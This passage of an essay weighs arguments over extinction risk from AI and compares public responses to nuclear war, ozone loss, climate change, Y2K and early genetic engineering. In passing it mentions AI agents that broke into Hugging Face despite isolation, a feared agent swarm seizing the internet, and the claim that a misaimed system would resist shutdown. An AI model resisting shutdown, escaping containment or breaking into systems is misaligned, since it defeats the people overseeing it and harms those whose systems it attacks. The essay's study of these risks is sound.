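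The study found 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned extinction (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral). The models compared each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them (82%), the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that did not follow from another one. The table compares how often each kind of premise was a root of conflict with how often speakers used it.

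| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

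Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their views, so they don't refute Ng or PauseAI. Someone motivated by vanity or fear can still argue from respectable premises. Podcast guests also differ from the public, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that persuaded them. But the study does identify a disagreement that would remain even if everyone's motives were pure, and research or time could settle much of it.

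### What follows from explaining a belief

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake biting its tail, and he was right that benzene is a ring. Likewise, AI could still kill everyone even if Ng is right about every person who warns of extinction, and it could still be harmless even if the public is deep in denial.

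Psychological explanations can still weaken a person's testimony. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that extinction is a serious danger. She assumes that insiders would be 90% likely to warn the public if it were, and 30% likely if it weren't. When she hears them warn, she should raise her estimate to 25%, because 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. Then she reads Ng and decides that insiders crave attention so much that they would be 90% likely to warn in either case. Their warning is then no longer evidence of danger, so she should go back to 10%, but she has no reason to go to zero.

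If people would be calm about AI whether or not it was dangerous, because they can't bear the thought of extinction or because nobody around them looks worried, then their calm is likewise no evidence that AI is safe.

Explanations of this kind weaken bare numbers more than they weaken arguments. The credibility of Hubinger's 10% estimate depends on trust in him, so his motives and surroundings matter. But no matter who claims that a system with the wrong aim would resist being switched off, anyone can examine the claim. Ng himself says that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should count most.

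### Sincerity, incidents and small chances

People who warn of extinction often point to what they gave up or were prepared to lose, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's shares in OpenAI and Jacob Coxon's job at Anthropic. This is a good reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who already assume that the warnings are sincere.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, is a more useful witness because he has no stake in AI and hasn't made up his mind. He admits that he avoided the subject for fear of what it might require of him, so his calm was unexamined. He wondered whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face while doing nothing if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years. He had argued that AI would need wants in order to want to kill us, but he later saw that this was the kind of first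 objection that the other side had long had answers to. He doesn't say that those answers are right, only that a sceptic needs a reply to them.

The incidents of 2026 are also evidence, but stronger for some steps of the argument than for others. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, yet accepts that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Amodei's fear of a swarm taking over the internet is "not obviously outside the realm of possibility". The incidents have made a disaster on the internet easier to believe in, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI could survive without people, the question on which Richards and colleagues rest their case.

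Finally, an unlikely danger can still deserve action. Richards and colleagues compare this idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero would justify any measure to avoid it. But extinction is a finite loss for the people alive today, and it is large enough to take seriously even at a low probability. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the expected deaths come to about 30 million. Gowers notes that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million expected lives.

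Richards and colleagues also say that society spends relatively little on asteroids because a strike is improbable. Still, NASA spent over $300 million on its DART mission, which hit a small asteroid in 2022 to test whether people could deflect one. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance that an asteroid or comet permanently ruins humanity's future this century at about one in a million, thousands of times below the superforecasters' figure for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the asteroid estimate rests on evidence and the AI one doesn't. But that is a reason to spend money on finding out more, and their *AI as Normal Technology* does call for making it a leading aim of policy to reduce uncertainty.

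The sceptics mainly object to drastic measures that assume superintelligence will be hard to control. They think that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, such measures would make things much worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few hands. Incident reports, outside testing and stronger cyber defences make sense on either view, while a halt makes sense only if the danger is fairly large. The sceptics therefore have a reasonable case against a halt, but a much weaker one against the less drastic measures, many of which they support.

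### Telling reasonable calm from failure

If calm about extinction from AI is reasonable, it should survive hearing the arguments for the danger. At the Harvard event where Nate Soares spoke, most newcomers to the subject raised their estimates of the danger afterwards, while none of the self-described experts did. In that small, self-selected audience, the newcomers' earlier calm had rested partly on not having heard the arguments. Repeating the test with a representative sample, and giving a sceptic as much time as Soares, would show how much of the public's calm also depends on not having heard them.

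If people are calm because of the evidence, their reactions should also depend more on events than on personalities. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the agents' break-ins in the summer got a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation got far more coverage, although it revealed little about what AI can do. They attribute the difference to hacks being in the news every day and extinction being visceral. Neither the earlier quiet nor the later alarm seems to have come from weighing evidence.

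Some sceptics have also said in advance what would change their minds. For Richards and colleagues, it would be progress towards an economy that runs without people, or governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades and people and organisations to stay in control. If factories, mines and power stations began to run without staff within a few years and the sceptics didn't change their minds, their calm would no longer be reasonable. The warnings are harder to test. Hubinger could be right to say 10% and everyone would still most likely be alive in 2036, so survival alone would barely count against him. Amodei's fear that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is easier to check, though he too said only that it could happen.

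Societies can neglect even dangers that have all the evidence the sceptics ask for, such as pandemics. In 2019 an international panel warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that preparing would cost most countries a dollar or two per person each year. Narayanan and Kapoor report that governments never carried out most of the recommendations that such panels have made since 2009, and that even after Covid-19 they provided only a fraction of the money needed.

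## How societies met other dangers

Societies have neglected pandemics but acted on other dangers, sometimes before anyone had died. A good explanation of the muted response to AI should account for both the neglect and the action. An obstacle present in every case can't explain why societies dealt with some dangers and not others. Five cases are useful for comparison: nuclear war, damage to the ozone layer, climate change, the year-2000 computer fault and early genetic engineering.

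### Schell and Lifton on nuclear war

Nuclear war is the closest parallel, and writers puzzled over people's calm about it long before AI. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) described a "peculiar failure of response" in which hundreds of millions of people accepted that nuclear weapons could kill them at any moment but did nothing about it. The world then had about 50,000 warheads.

Several of his explanations have since reappeared in the debate about AI. He thought people feel sick when they face the danger and well again when they push it out of mind. He also noticed that people find it hard not to conclude that all is well when nobody else seems alarmed. He observed that raising the subject had become faintly embarrassing, like a student enthusiasm that serious people outgrow. Yudkowsky made much the same argument about AI 35 years later.

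Schell's other explanations are less familiar. After Nagasaki the weapons multiplied but destroyed no more cities, so people could avoid thinking about them. He supposed attitudes would be very different if one bomb had gone off in a city every year. He also pointed out that a danger to everything leaves nowhere safe, so nobody saw money or migrants leaving threatened places. This may be one reason investors' behaviour reveals so little about extinction risk from AI, although people who expected to die soon could still save less. Finally, Americans had paid for the weapons, and to face the danger they also had to see themselves as potential mass killers. This explanation applies much less to people who subscribe to a chatbot.

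Schell thought denial might come partly from a love of life, and he did not despise it. According to The New Republic, he believed that readers who considered only the horror were as likely to become apathetic as to act, so he went on to discuss what extinction would mean.

Not all opponents of nuclear weapons accepted that extinction was likely. In a 1982 article, Brian Martin found little scientific basis for the idea that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He suggested that some people exaggerated the danger to excuse their inaction, since nobody can prepare for the end of everything. In *The fate of extinction arguments* (1983), he identified three basic claims in Schell's book: that a full-scale war could well end the human species, that extinction would be immeasurably worse than any smaller massacre, and that the system of nation-states was the root of the problem.

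Robert Jay Lifton's explanation was psychic numbing, which he defined as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel" in a conversation that he and Carroll published after Russia invaded Ukraine. He had first seen it in Hiroshima survivors, who stopped feeling so that they could go on living among the dead, and he came to think that everyone else had a milder numbness towards future wars. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he says that people took in the danger of the hydrogen bomb but then kept it out of their awareness.

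Lifton also thought that governments encouraged numbing. His *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (1987) describes a panel that American officials set up in 1956 to study whether the public would support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel, which included psychiatrists and other physicians, concluded that stressing annihilation made most people want to avoid such a war at any cost. It recommended calm local discussions with fewer images of disaster, but officials showed little enthusiasm for holding them. The heads of AI companies publicise the danger of AI while the American president plays it down, so official reassurance can't be the whole reason for the public's calm.

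Lifton explains quiet years by numbing and years of protest by people breaking out of it, so his theory fits any year. He may have missed this weakness because he belonged to the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons. Testing the theory would require knowing what changed between the quiet years and the years of protest.

### From fallout to the Freeze

Americans' fear of nuclear war rose and fell more than Schell's account suggests. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) begins with the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were testing hydrogen bombs in the open air. In 1954, American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and by 1959 radioactive strontium-90 was turning up in wheat and milk. One campaign group ran an advertisement showing Benjamin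 Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a small girl above the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, and the movement against the weapons collapsed. The share of Americans who named war as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, disbanded after only 25 came to the one in the spring of 1964. Both countries went on building weapons, and the world's stock roughly doubled over the next two decades.

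Boyer considers whether the danger really had shrunk, and rejects the idea because of the arms race. He may be too quick to dismiss it. Relations between the two governments had improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and war could have become less likely even as the weapons multiplied. Still, people relaxed after the treaty had dealt with fallout, the part of the problem that contaminated their children's milk. Something similar could happen with AI. If companies built quieter data centers and paid for their own electricity, much of the local anger would probably fade, but the risk of extinction would be unchanged.

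By the early 1980s people were afraid again. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, and 77% wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. But people seldom worried about nuclear war, and Fiske sums up their response as "Most people do nothing." She compares the average citizen to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying, carries on with normal life and believes she can't change the odds.

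This is very close to what American polls found about AI in 2026. Fiske's explanation is that most people do little about any political issue beyond voting, and that there was no evidence they expected their actions to matter. Her later article *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987) warns psychologists against assuming that nuclear war should be different from other issues. If she is right, most people's inaction can be explained without a special theory about extinction.

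Most Americans also did nothing during the nuclear freeze campaign, the largest protest movement the country had seen. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, traces it to Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher who in 1979 urged peace groups to ask both superpowers to halt the arms race together, instead of asking the United States to halt alone. The first popular vote on a freeze, in western Massachusetts in November 1980, won in 59 of 62 towns. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, by Wittner's count, though a Macmillan history textbook gives 750,000. Even the higher figure was less than half of one percent of Americans. That autumn voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that asked them, and the campaign group Nukewatch says that 60% of some 18 million voters were in favour.

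The writer Bill McKibben credited Schell's book with an "outsized role in catalyzing" this movement, according to Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*. The book must have helped, but the Massachusetts vote came more than a year before it was published.

The Freeze did not achieve what it demanded. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. Polls that year found 72% support on average, yet Ronald Reagan, who opposed the idea, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. Voters who wanted a freeze evidently cared more about other things, as voters who wanted stricter rules for AI did in 2026.

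But the Freeze worried the White House. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said that officials had seen it as a threat to their weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election in 1984. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and by the early 1990s both sides were cutting their arsenals. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit. Lifton adds that Yevgeny Chazov, a cardiologist and friend of Gorbachev, gave Gorbachev the physicians' papers on what a nuclear war would do to medical care. But there were other causes. Reagan had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, before the Freeze reached its height, and Gorbachev badly needed to spend less on weapons.

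Protest against nuclear weapons faded again. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) describes the New York march as its peak, and FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) reports that nuclear weapons rank exceptionally low among Americans' concerns.

The resemblance to AI is strongest in the rivalry between two powers that each fear falling behind. An opinion piece in Common Dreams also compares the AI insiders of 2026 to the atomic scientists who campaigned for limits on what they had built, and concludes that only a government can impose such limits. But governments owned the missiles, which earned no revenue, while private companies own the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Nuclear arsenals were also easier to monitor than AI because satellites could count missile silos, and the public knew what had happened to Hiroshima. To make AI easier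 to monitor, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments gather the most powerful AI chips in places that inspectors can watch.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting up to the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there, and each chlorine atom released could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, but Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most sprays.

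In 1975 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dismissed the theory that they destroy ozone as science fiction. The company promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a danger to health. Production for other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Two years later, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined the agreement.

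The Montreal Protocol had opponents in Washington. Newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, preferred hats and sunglasses to regulation, though he said they had misrepresented him. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The economist Scott Barrett has used these figures to show that the United States would have gained by cutting its CFCs even if no other country had.

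DuPont had also changed its position. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits and said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. This is a counterexample to the Common Dreams writer's doubt that American executives had ever before asked for limits on their own product. Such a request may depend on the company expecting to sell the replacement, as DuPont did. Even then, DuPont refused in early March 1988 to honour its 1975 promise, and gave way a few weeks later when an international panel confirmed that ozone was thinning outside Antarctica too.

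AI resembles this case in that a few companies make the dangerous product, and they have promised to stop if the evidence requires it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has also proposed a substitute called "tool AI", systems that are powerful at particular jobs but cannot act independently across all of them. But a refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, whereas tool AI would not satisfy a customer who wants to replace a whole department, and still less a government that wants superintelligence before its rivals.

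### Climate change

In June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told US senators that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992 and agreed at Kyoto in 1997 to binding emissions cuts for rich countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that exempted poorer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1988.

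Climate change had advantages that AI lacks. Scientists had reliable, continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air going back to 1958, policymakers had an agreed vocabulary, and most Americans say they are worried. These advantages were not enough to bring quick progress, because in 1988 nearly every factory, car and power station depended on fossil fuels, and nothing else could do the same work as cheaply. Progress sped up as alternatives became cheaper, with the cost of solar power falling by roughly 90% during the 2010s.

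Most of the reasons people give for neglecting great dangers apply equally to ozone and climate. Resilience's *Why don't humans respond to extinction-level risks?* (2024), by Kurt Cobb, lists six: people don't understand complex systems, individuals can't fix the problem, taking the risk is profitable, the harm seems far off, people expect technology to solve the problem, and humanity has always survived so far. Few people understood the chemistry of the stratosphere, no individual could repair the ozone layer, and the worst harm was decades away. Profit differed most between the two cases, because the companies that made CFCs could earn money from replacing them.

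AI companies are closer to the oil companies, because their product has no equally profitable replacement and millions of people already use it. But a government would have to deal with far fewer companies to limit AI than to limit the burning of coal and oil.

### The year-2000 fault and Asilomar

Sceptics about AI sometimes cite the year-2000 computer fault (Y2K) as a scare that came to nothing. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, an American programmer, warned about this in print in 1971, but hardly anyone listened. Peter de Jager's article "Doomsday 2000" reached a wider audience in 1993, and most of the repairs took place in the last few years of the decade. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. Public worry grew in 1998 and faded in 1999 as the repairs progressed.

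Little went wrong when the year 2000 began, although a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and about 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. Countries such as Italy spent much less and had few problems, but they may have relied less on computers or benefited from repairs that software makers had made elsewhere. The quiet outcome therefore doesn't show that the warnings were foolish. If AI companies spend heavily on safety and nothing terrible happens, people will disagree in the same way about whether the spending was needed.

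The Y2K bug was an easy danger to act on because the deadline was fixed, engineers knew the fault, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Repairs protected the company that paid for them, so it had no reason to wait for its rivals. An AI company does have a reason to wait for its rivals, and no test can show that it has removed the danger.

Biologists showed in the 1970s that a profession can pause some of its own work. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and Paul Berg of Stanford was planning an experiment with genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents. In 1971 a colleague asked him what would happen if those genes ended up in bacteria that live in the human gut. The question alarmed Berg, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off from certain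 experiments, and as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, when the danger proved smaller than feared.

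The public was barely involved until 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings about Harvard's plans. The pause lasted about seven months, and no company yet had a product to lose.

AI researchers have deliberately copied this example. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought them to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever both signed but continued to compete. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell cites the original Asilomar meeting as evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but he concedes that the economic value of human-level AI makes restraint much harder. Berg gave a similar warning in 2008, advising scientists at publicly funded institutions to settle on rules early, because once corporate scientists dominated a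 field it would "simply be too late." By that standard, AI researchers lost the chance to settle the matter among themselves many years ago.

The containment rules are also hard to apply to AI. Biologists could weaken a bacterium and check that it died outside the laboratory, but isolation did not contain the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Which conditions went with action

| Danger | Recognised | Action | Public concern | Who bore the cost | Substitute or measurement |
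|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1945 | Test ban, 1963; treaties cutting missiles, 1987 and 1991 | High around 1959 and 1982, low in between | Governments and arms makers | No substitute; missiles could be counted |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | US aerosol ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Enough to halve US aerosol sales | A few chemical companies and their customers | Substitutes within years; ozone measured from the 1950s |
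| Climate change | 1988 | Treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015, while emissions rose | Wide, but rarely a top priority | Nearly everyone, fossil fuel companies most | Clear measurement; cheap substitutes only from the 2010s |
| Year-2000 fault | 1971, widely from 1993 | Repairs, mostly 1996–1999 | Rose in 1998, then faded | Owners of computers | Known repair and fixed date |
| Genetic engineering | 1971–1973 | Pause, 1974; Asilomar, 1975; US guidelines, 1976 | Very low until 1976 | A small number of laboratories | Safer bacteria; no measure of the risk |
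| Extinction from AI | By specialists for decades, publicly in 2023 | Disclosure laws; short delays by companies | Wide, but rarely a top priority | AI companies, investors and users | No equal substitute or agreed measure |

Public concern is a poor predictor of whether societies acted. The biologists acted when hardly anyone outside their field was worried, and governments have done too little about the climate for decades although most people were worried about it. Numbing and the difficulty of imagining large numbers don't explain the differences well either. Both should have been strongest in the case of nuclear war, which still produced a mass movement and several treaties.

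The cases divide more clearly by how much people had to give up in order to act. Action was quick and fairly complete when the people making the sacrifices were few, were protecting themselves, or expected to sell a replacement. It was slow or partial when it meant giving up something that governments or whole economies relied on. This supports the explanations based on incentives and rivalry over the psychological ones. Measurements of the danger seem to help but aren't essential, since the biologists acted without any, and action on climate change was slow or partial even though scientists had plenty.

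This is a weak inference. The five cases are famous and mostly American, and anyone who chooses them already knows how they ended. Many rules would fit five cases that differ in so many ways. Reagan was president when governments agreed to both the Montreal Protocol and the treaty on medium-range missiles, so the table fits a theory that credits Reagan almost as well. The table's judgements are also debatable. Someone who attributes the missile treaties entirely to Gorbachev would not count them as a response to public fear. Only nuclear war resembles AI in the scale of the harm people feared.

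Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades even though, as with CFCs, a few companies made the additive and a substitute existed. In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, although they knew that alcohol would also work. The companies that sold the additive held patents on it, but nobody could patent alcohol. Several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned the government the next year that the exhaust could slowly poison the public. The United States didn't begin to phase out lead until the 1970s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, Algeria, stopped in 2021.
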